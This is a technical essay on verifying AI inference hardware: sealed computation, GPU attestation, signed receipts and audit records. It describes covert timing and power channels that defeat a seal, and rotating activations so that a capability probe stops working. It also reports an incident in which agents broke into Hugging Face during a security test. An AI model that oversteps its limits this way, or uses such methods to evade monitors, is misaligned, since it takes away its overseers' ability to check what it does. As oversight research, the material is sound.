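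Covert timing channels are harder to close, because the host decides when the virtual machine runs. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum mention this control only as a reason the host can always refuse service, but the host could also use it to send messages to the workload. It might pause the machine briefly for a 1 and let it run for a 0, and the workload could detect the pauses by counting its own steps. At an assumed 500 bits per second, the host could send 425 bits during the 0.85-second session, and "hello" takes only 40. The workload could send the prompt out by keeping the GPU busy or idle in a pattern that shows up on the host's power meter. Gloria Z points out that memory encryption does not hide access patterns either.

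The host would need about six seconds to send a 500-word answer at the assumed rate, because the answer has about 3,000 characters and good compression reduces English text to roughly one bit per character. A yes-or-no answer needs only one bit. The embassy could refuse to sign after unusual pauses and deny the workload precise clocks, although a program can make a rough clock by counting in parallel. These measures would slow the channel without closing it. A state hiding a data centre might go to the trouble of using the channel, but a host that only wants cheaper hardware has little reason to.

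Even a perfect seal can't exclude work that other machines finished before sealing. Preloaded answers are one example, but the model's weights hold the results of far more computation. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes roughly 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Producing a 1,000-token answer takes about 6 × 10¹³. The seal covers only the computation that produces the answer, about one part in 30 billion of the total. This is enough for a customer worried about outsourced prompts, but a regulator can't use it to learn where the model was trained.

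### Serving large models

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Servers often hold eight GPUs, so the seal has to cover multiple servers and the links between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of links between accelerators outside the scope of their design. Gloria Z lists among the unsolved practical problems that frontier models are too large for a single trusted execution environment (TEE).

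One way to extend the protocol is to run an embassy on every server and split the message key among them. For N servers,

k = k_W ⊕ k₁ ⊕ k₂ ⊕ … ⊕ k_N

where k_W is the workload's share and each embassy holds one of the others. An embassy releases its share only after it has limited its server to encrypted connections with the other servers in the group. The workload therefore cannot read the prompt until every server is sealed. No embassy may reopen its connections until the workload has committed to the answer, since one open server would be enough to let help in. The group has to wait for its slowest member at both ends, and encrypting the links adds a further cost.

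Giving up batching probably reduces throughput more. To produce each token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, but one read can serve many requests. A 30-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 60 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so one pass takes about 18 milliseconds. That gives about 56 tokens per second for a single request, or nearly 1,800 for a batch of 32 (ignoring smaller delays).

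The host can seal 32 requests together without weakening the proof, as long as they all arrive before the embassy releases any key. Admitting a new request during the session would break the inward seal, because an accomplice could send one that contains the answer to someone else's prompt. The places in a batch therefore stay empty after the shorter answers finish. If the average answer has 300 tokens and the longest has 1,200, the chip produces only a quarter of the tokens it could have produced by refilling those places.

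Some of an agent's tools, such as a program that runs the model's code, can be inside the seal, but a live web search cannot. The embassy could fetch the pages itself, so the task would not have to be split into separate sessions. If it uses only approved sites and signs a hash of each page, the user can see exactly what came in. The search terms still reveal part of the prompt, and the embassy needs an encrypted connection to the site so that the host cannot replace the results.

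Interruptions also make the model repeat work. Before a model generates new text, it processes everything it has received so far, a step called prefill. Denneman (2026), in *Understanding Activation Memory in Mixture of Experts Models*, observes that an agent can trigger another prefill each time it pauses, receives more context or resumes. The host can normally avoid much of this by keeping the cache of earlier tokens, but a strong outward seal erases it. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and makes 20 tool calls that each return 5,000 more, the model processes about 110,000 input tokens with the cache. If the embassy resets the memory at every call, the model processes about 1.26 million, more than eleven times as many.

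Bricman's goal of negligible overhead is therefore plausible for a small model on one GPU with few simultaneous users, but much less so for a busy service or a long agent task. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published measurements of the overhead of the seal itself. The results for Cabin and for the WebAssembly design come from processor benchmarks, and neither system had to seal and unseal a GPU running a language model. A useful test would run the same service with and without certificates and compare the cost per token and the waiting time at different levels of demand.

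### Metering capabilities

Bricman also wants the embassy to measure which of the model's capabilities a session used. It would do this by reading *activations*, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. For example, a government institute could send prompts about a classified subject, with a message that only the embassy can read telling it to record the resulting activation patterns under a numbered capability. In later sessions the embassy would look for those patterns and add to a running total when it found them. If users also proved their location, the embassy could keep a total for each country. A host could then show that it had not sold users in a given country more than an agreed amount of help with, say, biological weapons.

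A *linear probe* is a simple way to recognise such a pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an introduction to interpretability jargon, explains it using a model with three neurons. A researcher gives the model various texts about cats and averages the activations, which might come to (0.8, 0, 0.35). This average defines a direction, and the researcher tests a new text by measuring how far its activations point that way. If they are (0.4, 0.9, 0.2), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.39, and dividing by the direction's length, about 0.87, gives a score of about 0.45. A basic meter could add up all the token scores in a session that exceed some threshold.

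The published evidence supports only parts of this plan. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference* located a model's components in GPU memory without relying on knowledge of its architecture, but it did not measure capabilities. NVIDIA's standard measuring tool gives only totals for the whole memory, so the experiment used another tool to modify the GPU programs as they loaded so that they recorded the addresses they used. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. This suggests that reading activations from very large models is feasible, but Goodfire did it by modifying the inference software, which an embassy may be unable to do if the software is secret.

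A dishonest host could also change the model so that the probe no longer works. Write a for the activations at some point in the model, W for the weights that process them next, and R for a rotation. Then

W a = (W R⁻¹)(R a)

so the host can rotate the activations and adjust the next weights to compensate, and the result is the same. The probe, however, still measures the old direction. The embassy could refuse to use its meters whenever a hash of the weights changed, but it would then need new sample prompts after every legitimate update to the model.

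Metering also conflicts with the way enclaves protect secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe accelerators that switch off debugging and measuring functions during confidential work, because those functions could expose the data. Gloria Z cites the *CounterSEVeillance* attacks, which used a processor's performance counters to recover secrets from confidential virtual machines. A workable meter would have to let the embassy, but not the host, read activations. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference* does not report a test in confidential mode.

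## How a chip proves its identity

In the worked example, the embassy signed statements that named chip G-5521. The embassy is a program, so it has to get that number from the GPU over a connection that the host may control, and the host could reply in the GPU's place. NVIDIA addresses this by putting a secret key into each of its data-centre GPUs at the factory. Every later signature about the chip depends on that key.

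### From the fuse to the signed report

NVIDIA burns the key into fuses in the silicon during manufacture, and NVIDIA states that the key never reaches software, firmware or the host. The company publishes only an outline of the rest, so much of the public detail comes from researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, modified the open parts of NVIDIA's driver to watch an H100 start up, then compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They describe roughly these steps:

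1. Boot code that nobody can change starts first. The GPU then loads further firmware and checks NVIDIA's signature on it.
2. The GPU combines its fused secret with hashes of particular firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key.
3. The GPU uses its fused identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.
4. When a verifier sends a nonce, the GPU returns a report that contains the nonce and 64 measurement records (hashes of firmware and settings). It signs the report with the attestation key.

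Write s for the fused secret, m for the firmware hashes and a for the attestation key. Then

a = F(s, m)

where F is a one-way function. A security update changes m and so gives the GPU a new attestation key. An attacker who had extracted only the old key could not pass as the updated GPU, whereas an attacker who had extracted s could compute the key for any firmware.

The verifier then checks a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which are for the factory's provisioning system, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. Because a compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, the verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's. It also queries an NVIDIA server to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, for example because a key was stolen.

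The verifier compares the measurements with signed lists of approved hashes. It downloads these lists using the report's version numbers for the driver and the card's built-in firmware. If any hash is outside the approved values, the GPU fails. According to IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, anyone can query the NVIDIA service that holds the lists, which also cover network cards and the switches that connect GPUs.

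NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results a verifier can report, including whether the nonce matches, the signature is valid, secure boot is on and debugging is off. None of these results covers the model or program the GPU is running, so a GPU could pass every check regardless of what it runs.

The GPU's certificate may have no practical expiry date. Intel (2026), whose verification service covers NVIDIA GPUs as well as Intel processors, publishes a sample result in which the GPU's certificate lasts until 31 December 9999, while the certificates on the approved hashes expire in late 2027. NVIDIA can therefore invalidate a compromised GPU's identity only by revoking its certificate, and a verifier that skips the revocation check would keep accepting the GPU indefinitely. Intel's service normally forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, and returns no result if NVIDIA's server doesn't respond. Intel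 also offers a local verifier, but it still gets the approved hashes and revocation status from NVIDIA.

Outsiders cannot confirm much of what happens inside the chip, so a verifier has to rely on NVIDIA's account of much of the design. For example, Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors handles attestation, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They argue that the answer does not affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

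### Joining the processor's report to the GPU's

The embassy runs on the CPU, which the GPU's report does not cover. Intel states that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. The confidential virtual machine needs its own attestation, which starts from a secret in the CPU. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a small separate processor on AMD's chips that starts before the main cores and signs reports with a key derived from fuses. On Intel's TDX, as *PAL*M* (2026) explains, the CPU computes a keyed checksum over the measurements of the virtual machine and of the TDX software, together with any data the virtual machine adds. Only the same machine can check that checksum, so an Intel enclave on that machine checks it and signs a version that outsiders can check, called a quote.

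A customer could receive two valid reports that come from different machines. Suppose the host runs the approved embassy on a machine in Lisbon with an old GPU that can't attest. The host also owns G-5521, which is busy with other work in another building. It passes the customer's nonce to both machines, then sends back the CPU's report from the Lisbon machine with the GPU's report from G-5521. Both reports are genuine and fresh, but G-5521 never processed the prompt.

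Intel's combined attestation collects the CPU and GPU evidence separately and verifies both in one request. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) goes further by putting the GPU's report inside the user-data field of the TDX quote, so that the CPU's signature covers both. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on Kubernetes, likewise includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each machine.

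Nesting shows that the virtual machine had the GPU's report when it requested the quote. It doesn't show where the report came from, because a program in the virtual machine could have received it over the network. The join therefore depends on the software in the virtual machine. The approved embassy must fetch the report from the GPU it is using and reject reports from anywhere else.

The embassy can do this using the encrypted session between the driver and the GPU. The two set up the session at start-up with SPDM, a standard protocol in which a device can sign its half of the key exchange with a certified key. If the embassy checks that the signatures on the key exchange and the report trace back to the same device certificate, it can confirm that only the GPU that signed the report can decrypt what it sends. The CPU's signature then shows the customer that the approved embassy is running,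 and the embassy's public code shows that it would not have signed without checking the GPU.

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a 2025 news article, points out that NVIDIA's reports are not bound to a particular virtual machine. The embassy's check has to supply that binding, but a host that has stolen the CPU's key can defeat the check by signing for an embassy that isn't running.

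Unlike ordinary confidential computing, sealed computation requires the embassy to find every accelerator attached to the virtual machine, because the certificate means that the workload used *at most* the named hardware. Otherwise, a host could attach G-5521 to get the certificate and use a second, unlisted chip for the work. One of Intel's client programs already returns an error if it finds an unsupported GPU, but it checks only for NVIDIA GPUs. An embassy would need a stricter rule and should refuse to seal if it finds any device it does not recognise.

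Engineers are working on stronger ways to bind GPUs to the CPUs and virtual machines that use them. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026), a draft standard for Microsoft's Azure cloud, calls for a cryptographic binding between CPU, virtual machine and GPUs before anyone releases secrets to them, so that a host cannot substitute one part. Trusted I/O, a hardware approach, would let the CPU's own security software authenticate the GPU and give it access to the virtual machine's private memory. According to Gu and colleagues, the Linux kernel gained initial support for encrypted links and device authentication in February 2026, but the NVIDIA driver release they consulted still used the older method of passing encrypted data through a shared buffer. AMD's processor reports can show whether Trusted I/O is active, but such a flag would not identify the GPU.

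The current method leaves some gaps. Gu and colleagues examined the shared buffer on an H100 machine and found that the contents of commands were encrypted but most of the information around them was not. A host could change the pointers that track which command comes next, and so might reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and call it a partial loss of integrity. In sealed computation, such interference could spoil an answer, and the pattern of reordering might serve as another covert channel into the workload. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, a test by the security firm CENSUS of TDX with H100s on Google's cloud, found that the basic attestation and isolation worked as intended but that some weaknesses needed attention.

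### Eight GPUs at once

In an eight-GPU server, each GPU has its own fused key and produces its own report. Intel's service accepts up to eight reports in one request and returns a result for each, plus an overall pass or fail. An overall pass would not show that the eight GPUs were working together, or even in the same server. NVIDIA's list of results has an optional entry for each GPU's connections to the NVSwitches, the chips that route traffic among GPUs. A verifier could use it to check that all eight GPUs connect to the same switches. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that its newest NVLink switch chip can attest to its own firmware.

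The links between the GPUs need protection too. Gu and colleagues report that the multi-GPU confidential mode on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves the direct NVLink connections unencrypted for speed. Someone with physical access to those links or switches might read the activations passing between GPUs, or insert data that the embassy's network controls would not detect. According to NVIDIA, the later Blackwell generation encrypts these links for up to eight GPUs, and an inward seal on an eight-GPU server should require that feature.

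Blackwell's larger memory also helps with large models. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so six can hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, which would need thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. One embassy on one server could then cover the model, without the shared keys that a seal across several servers would need. The embassy's certificate should still list every GPU in the virtual machine.

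### A serial number, a certificate or an unnamed chip

The weakest form of chip identity is a serial number that the driver reports. On an ordinary rented machine, the host controls the reporting software and can make it return any number. A certificate unique to the device is much stronger, because the chip can prove that it holds the matching private key. A chip can also prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. Intel's early attestation scheme for SGX did this with *group signatures*, where each chip in a large group has a different private key but one public key verifies all their signatures, so the verifier learns only that some member of the group signed. Intel shut that service down in 2025.

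| System | What a remote party normally gets | How the name can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | A certificate unique to the processor, and a chip number in the report | The processor signs with a key that AMD issues for the cloud company instead of its own key, and the report leaves the chip number blank |
| Intel TDX | A certificate unique to the platform, which may contain several processors | A trusted service checks the certificate and passes on only the result |
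| NVIDIA GPUs | A certificate unique to the GPU, and an identifier called a *ueid* | A trusted service checks the certificate and passes on only the result |

The ueid, or universal entity identifier, takes its name from an internet standard for attestation, which defines it as a permanent identifier for one manufactured device. Intel's sample result shows a different 48-digit number for each GPU. An early version of NVIDIA's results also included the GPU's UUID, the identifier shown by ordinary management software, but later versions omit it. Many customers don't need either number. *EnclaveX* (2026), a platform for confidential AI, describes GPU attestation as verifying that a GPU is an NVIDIA-made Hopper chip running in confidential mode, which concerns the kind of chip rather than the individual one.

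Bricman's claim about a unique chip needs the device certificate, because AMD's shared cloud key would show only that some processor in a company's fleet had signed. The GPU's certificate distinguishes G-5521 from every other GPU, as long as nobody has copied its key. But it doesn't identify the chip's buyer or the licence that covers it, so a regulator would need a register that matches certificates to sales records. The certificate also stays the same if the host moves G-5521 to another country.

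A permanent identifier can reveal more than a host wants to share. Suppose a competitor buys enough certified answers on Monday to see 100 different chips, and does the same on Tuesday. Ten chips appear on both days. If the host assigns requests at random, the competitor can estimate how many chips serve certified requests:

100 × 100 / 10 = 1,000

That is a problem for a scheme that depends on hosts joining voluntarily. The embassy could reduce it by signing a pseudonym instead of the ueid,

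P = H(d ‖ v ‖ r)

where d is the ueid, v is the name of the customer and r is a secret that only the host's embassies know. The same customer would see the same P whenever it used the same chip, but two customers could not tell from their pseudonyms that they had shared one. A regulator entitled to the real number could receive d. The weakness is that customers could no longer see the chip's certificates, since these would give the identity away. They would have to trust an intermediary to check them. NVIDIA may also learn which chips people are verifying, because a revocation query has to specify a certificate.

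### Keys from manufacturing variation

A *physical unclonable function*, or PUF, derives a key from small, random manufacturing variations instead of from fuses. One common type uses SRAM, the fast memory found on most chips. Each memory cell has two halves that are designed to be identical but always differ slightly. When the power comes on, the slightly stronger half usually determines whether the cell settles on 0 or 1. Thousands of cells form a pattern that differs between chips but stays nearly the same each time a given chip starts.

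"Nearly" is not good enough for a cryptographic key, so the chip has to correct errors. A small case shows how. In the factory, three cells read 101. The chip picks a secret bit, say 1, and writes it three times as 111. It then stores the helper value

101 ⊕ 111 = 010

Next month one cell flips and the chip reads 100. Combining this with the helper value gives

010 ⊕ 100 = 110

A majority vote restores 111, so the secret bit is 1 again. If the cells have no bias, the helper value can be public, because on its own it fits either secret bit equally well. Three cells per bit would be too few in practice. If each cell had a 10% chance of flipping, the vote would fail about 2.8% of the time, and a 128-bit key would be recovered correctly in only about 3% of starts. Real designs use longer codes that correct more errors.

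With a PUF, no key exists in the chip while the power is off, so an attacker cannot read one from the fuses with a microscope. The manufacturer also doesn't need to know the key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that CPU makers know the attestation key, or the secret it is derived from, and certify it under their own root. A chip with a PUF could create its key pair internally and release only the public half. Somebody would still have to record that public key in the factory and certify that it came from a genuine chip, so a verifier would depend on the manufacturer. A PUF also doesn't protect the key once the chip has reconstructed it, and heat and ageing make the readings less reliable.

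NVIDIA's account describes fused keys, so a GPU PUF would have to come in future chips. Existing GPUs do have physical traits that software can measure. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) use memory timings that a customer can take from inside a rented job. On a B200, which consists of two pieces of silicon, they found that crossing from one to the other added 30 clock cycles, about 15.5 nanoseconds. This kind of test can expose a host that rents out an older model as a B200. The result is a hashed summary of the measurements, not signed with a vendor key, so it is more useful to the customer who ran the test than to a regulator, who would have to trust that someone else's measurements were real.

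### The cost of confidential mode

These protections work only when the GPU runs in confidential mode, and encrypting its traffic takes time. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal inference performance, while its own measurements range from 92.5% to 99% of normal throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. It provides a check from outside NVIDIA, although Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential.ai, may have its own interest in the technology. Both this benchmark and NVIDIA's used TDX on the CPU side.

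| Benchmark | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), mostly generating text | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generating text | 2.8–3.6% |
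| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference with tuned and patched software | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference with the SGLang server as shipped | about 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

In confidential mode, the GPU's arithmetic is almost as fast as normal. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, and Asad and Grunseid traced part of it to the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a synthetic test that imitated a language model, each token required about 181 commands, and the time for one step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded all the commands in advance and submitted them as a single unit, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. When several GPUs work together, encrypting the traffic between them adds further delay, which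 helps explain why training slows down more.

The low figures therefore depend on software. NVIDIA's benchmark also used recent changes to the SGLang server and a related library. Bricman wants hosts to be able to keep their existing inference software, but a host that did so might lose a third of its throughput until somebody adapted the software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a relatively stable loss of throughput on the older chip. The larger model it tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than it could handle in normal mode.

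None of these benchmarks includes a seal. Sending commands adds a fixed overhead to each step, which a busy server can spread over many requests but a session sealed around one request cannot. Strong outward sealing is also slower if the embassy has to reload the model's weights after each session. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copying at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. At that rate, refilling 80 gigabytes of memory takes 8 seconds, compared with at least 1.25 seconds over an H100's unencrypted connection.

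## Signed receipts for single outputs

A GPU in confidential mode can prove which chip it is and what firmware it runs, but the proof doesn't include the prompt or the answer. Attestation normally describes a machine when it starts. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, attestation at launch has become a foundation of confidential computing, while continuous attestation of running machines remains largely undefined. If the Lisbon company's host started its machine on Monday and answered a prompt on Thursday, Monday's attestation report would be the same whatever the answer was.

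The embassy's certificate covers a single answer by sealing the workload while it computes, but a receipt doesn't require a seal. Instead, the workload signs a record of the request and the response, and the verifier relies on knowing which program signed it.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for such receipts. Tsyrulnikov submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is dated 5 July 2026 and expires on 6 January 2027. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has written software that issues and checks the receipts.

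### What the receipt adds

An AIR receipt contains hashes of the model, the request and the response, along with a hash of the machine's attestation document. Leaving out the minor fields, the two signed records are

D = Sign_v(m, K)

R = Sign_k(H(M), H(x), H(y), H(D), m, t, n)

The attestation document D contains the measurements m and the workload's public key K, signed with the hardware vendor's key v. To produce the receipt R, the workload uses its matching private key k to sign hashes of the model M, the request x, the response y and the document D, together with the measurements, the time t and an optional nonce n from the user.

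The workload generates k inside the TEE, so the host should never see it. The workload then has to get K into the hardware-signed document, a step known as *key binding*. On Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, it puts K in a field for user data before the hardware signs. Intel's TDX has only 64 bytes for this, so the workload fills them with a 64-byte hash of a longer string that includes K, the platform name and a session nonce. A verifier rebuilds the string, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the signed document.

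Without key binding, a host could generate a key on an ordinary laptop, sign anything with it, and include the hash of a genuine attestation document from one of its enclaves. A separate IETF draft, *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), describes a receipt that contains its own public key. That key lets a verifier confirm that nobody has altered the receipt, but it doesn't identify the issuer, so the verifier has to get the issuer's key from somewhere else.

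Tsyrulnikov also forbids using the receipt key for anything else. If the same key were used for login tokens or encrypted connections, an attacker might get data signed for one of those purposes and later pass it off to a verifier as a receipt.

### Checking one receipt

Tsyrulnikov includes a sample receipt for minilm-l6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. One signature covers all the receipt's main fields, but a verifier has to treat them differently from one another.

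| Field | Value in the sample | What a verifier can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | cyntrisec.com | A list of expected names, but the operator can write any name |
| Time | 21:20 UTC on 19 February 2025 | Nothing, because it comes from the workload's clock |
| Model name | minilm-l6-v2, version 1.0.0 | Nothing, because the operator chooses it |
| Model hash | 32 bytes | The hash of a known copy of the model |
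| Request and response hashes | 32 bytes each | The request and response, if the verifier has them |
| Attestation hash | 32 bytes | The attestation document |
| Measurements | Three 48-byte values | The measurements in the attestation document |
| Running time | 77 milliseconds | Nothing |
| Peak memory | 0 megabytes | Nothing |
| Security mode | Production | Nothing |

The verifier starts with the receipt itself:

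1. It checks the structure: the right type of record, no more than 65,536 bytes, and Ed25519 as the signature algorithm.
2. It checks the signature with K, before reading any of the fields.
3. It checks that all 16 required fields are present, that their values have the right form and that there are no unknown fields.
4. It applies its own rules, such as a maximum age, an expected model hash or a matching nonce.

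The sample receipt, dated 2025, passes all four steps unless the verifier sets an age limit that excludes it. But Tsyrulnikov has published the private key that signed it, so that programmers can test their software. Anyone could use that key to sign a receipt that passes for any model and any answer. The sample passes even though it lists a peak memory of zero megabytes, in which no model could run. The four steps show only that the receipt is well formed and that someone with the private key signed it.

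The platform checks connect the receipt to real hardware:

5. The verifier obtains the attestation document and checks that its hash matches the one in the receipt.
6. It checks the document's signature against the vendor's root key, in this case Amazon's.
7. It checks that the document contains the same K that verified the receipt.
8. It compares the receipt's measurements with those in the document, byte for byte.
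9. It checks that the measurements belong to an approved program, that debugging is off and that the firmware is up to date.

A receipt signed with the published test key should fail at step 7, because an approved program would generate a fresh key inside the enclave. The verifier also needs protection against replays before it can conclude that the receipt came from the TEE. It can supply a nonce, or keep a list of receipt numbers and reject repeats. The sample has no nonce, so the verifier would need the list.

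On TDX, a workload could pass step 8 while leaving out the most important measurements. The format requires the measurements of the basic platform, but the workload can omit any of those for the application. Tsyrulnikov therefore tells verifiers to decide in advance which measurements identify the program they expect, and to reject any receipt without them.

Cyntrisec's software has issued receipts on Nitro, on TDX in Google's cloud, and on a Google machine with an H100 GPU. As of July 2026, it performed the full platform check only on Nitro. On the Google machines, the receipt refers to an attestation document from start-up, but the signing key is in a different document. Tsyrulnikov treats those receipts as signed logs that do not prove they came from a TEE.

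### What a valid receipt leaves open

Suppose a host's program receives the Lisbon company's prompt, buys "hello" from a competitor over the internet, then hashes both and signs a receipt. The hashes are correct and the signature is valid. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that the hashes commit the workload to particular strings but do not prove that the model produced the response to that request. Only someone who has read the program can rule out the purchase, which is why step 9 matters so much.

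The model hash has the same weakness. A program could hash one file and run another, so the hash alone doesn't show that the program loaded the hashed model. Even if it did, the hash doesn't identify the exact computation, because inference software often compresses the weights or reorders the arithmetic to save time, which can slightly change the model's behavior.

A valid receipt shows that a key from an attested workload signed it, but not that the run took place around the time of the attestation. The hardware usually signs the attestation document when the workload starts, and the workload may go on signing receipts for weeks. If an attacker took over the program on Wednesday, measurements taken at startup on Monday would still match on Thursday. The receipt's timestamp doesn't prove when the run took place, because the workload supplies it and a Nitro enclave takes its time from the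 host.

An AIR receipt also covers only the CPU's TEE. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting it as evidence that a GPU was in confidential mode. A verifier who needs that evidence must check the GPU's report separately and make sure it comes from the same machine.

A host can also withhold receipts it doesn't want auditors to see. A gap in the receipts' sequence numbers may reveal that one is missing, but the numbering starts again whenever the workload restarts. A compromised workload could also assign its receipts any numbers.

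A hash does not hide a short answer, so a receipt could reveal whether a medical service answered "yes" or "no". The workload can add a secret random string to the answer before hashing it, but then a verifier needs that string as well as the text.

### Hardware signatures for each output

An AIR workload can attest once and sign many receipts afterwards. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tried a more direct method, in which the security chip signs a value that includes the output's hash. Sokolov starts from the signed logs in which AI agents record their actions, who authorised them and the outcomes. The agent's own software writes the log, so the log could still be complete and correctly signed even if the operator had secretly swapped the model.

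The experiment used swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM, on a single workstation. A simulated boot put measurements into four registers, one of which held a made-up value standing for the model. Sokolov then combined the hash of an agent's outcome with a fresh nonce, and the emulated TPM signed the result together with the register values. A small checking program examined four cases:

| Case | Result |
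|---|---|
| Correct registers and a fresh nonce | Accepted |
| A different value in the model's register | Valid signature, but the registers do not match the reference |
| The first signed record, sent again after a new nonce | Rejected as out of date |
| A forged outcome, presented with the first signed record | Rejected |

All four came out as designed, as expected, since each change affects a value that the signature covers. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that someone can build the scheme from existing tools.

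Sokolov makes no claim about security on real hardware, where an attacker would try to steal the key or interfere with the measurements. The checking program skipped parts of a full appraisal, including the certificates that lead back to a manufacturer. Sokolov used a synthetic agent log, did not measure a model file, and tested only one of several ways evidence can go out of date. The next step would be a study with a real TPM or TEE and a real model.

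The method improves on a start-up attestation in that each signature covers a fresh nonce, so the user learns that the machine had the expected measurements recently. But software still gives the TPM the hash to sign, so the signature ties an outcome to the machine's recorded state without showing that the model produced the outcome.

Sokolov points out that if a model samples its words at random, running it again can't verify the output unless the record includes the settings and the state of the random-number generator. The rerun also needs the same numerical software and hardware behaviour, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

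### Records of an agent's conduct

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for records about agents rather than single answers. Linux Foundation (2026) lists its developers as AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute and OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company that contributed the specification to the foundation in August 2026. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mention of the coalition from their statements.

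The project page for *TRACE v0.1* (2026) gives a sample record for an agent that processes payments. It includes:

- the model's name and a hash of its weights
- the TEE's type and measurement
- a hash of the rules that applied to the agent, and whether the system enforced them
- a hash of the log of tool calls, and the number of calls (three)
- the result of an outside verifier's appraisal
- a link to an entry in a public, append-only registry.

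The sample has no hash of a request or a response, so a customer couldn't use it to prove that an agent wrote a particular sentence. A bank could use it to show that the agent ran under version 1.2.0 of its rules and made three tool calls. AIR covers the sentence but contains much less information about the rules.

The sample lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and gives a hash of its weights. An operator that calls a closed model over the internet never has the weights, so it could only copy that hash from the provider. The operator's TEE would cover the agent's software and tools, but the model would run outside the TEE on another machine.

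OPAQUE has promoted TRACE by pointing to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OPAQUE argued that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. Its chief executive said that TRACE could "prove what they actually did". The sample record proves less than that. Its hash of the tool log can show that nobody changed the log afterwards, but not that the software logged every action.

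The specification is still a developer preview and may change before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads of its software package in ten weeks. Automated systems can download a package many times, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations use it.

### Receipts that include an audit result

A user may care less about a model's hash than about whether the model passed a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) builds a system that links a model's hash to its test results. It deals with a conflict between companies that want to keep their weights secret and auditors who want to keep their test questions secret so that nobody can prepare a model for them.

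Both sides encrypt their files and send them to an enclave whose code is public. The enclave runs the test, signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the signed record. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave loads the model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one. It returns the answer with a fresh attestation covering the model, prompt, answer and score. A user who trusts the public code then knows that the enclave loaded this model and used it for this answer. With an AIR receipt, someone has to read the workload's code to check this.

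Schnabl and colleagues tested the system with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), a summarisation test and a set of prompts that may provoke toxic answers. The model ran in a Nitro Enclave with four CPU cores, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each to fit the available memory. For comparison, they ran the 16-bit version on a GPU.

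| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary machine, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary machine, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| Nvidia L40S GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

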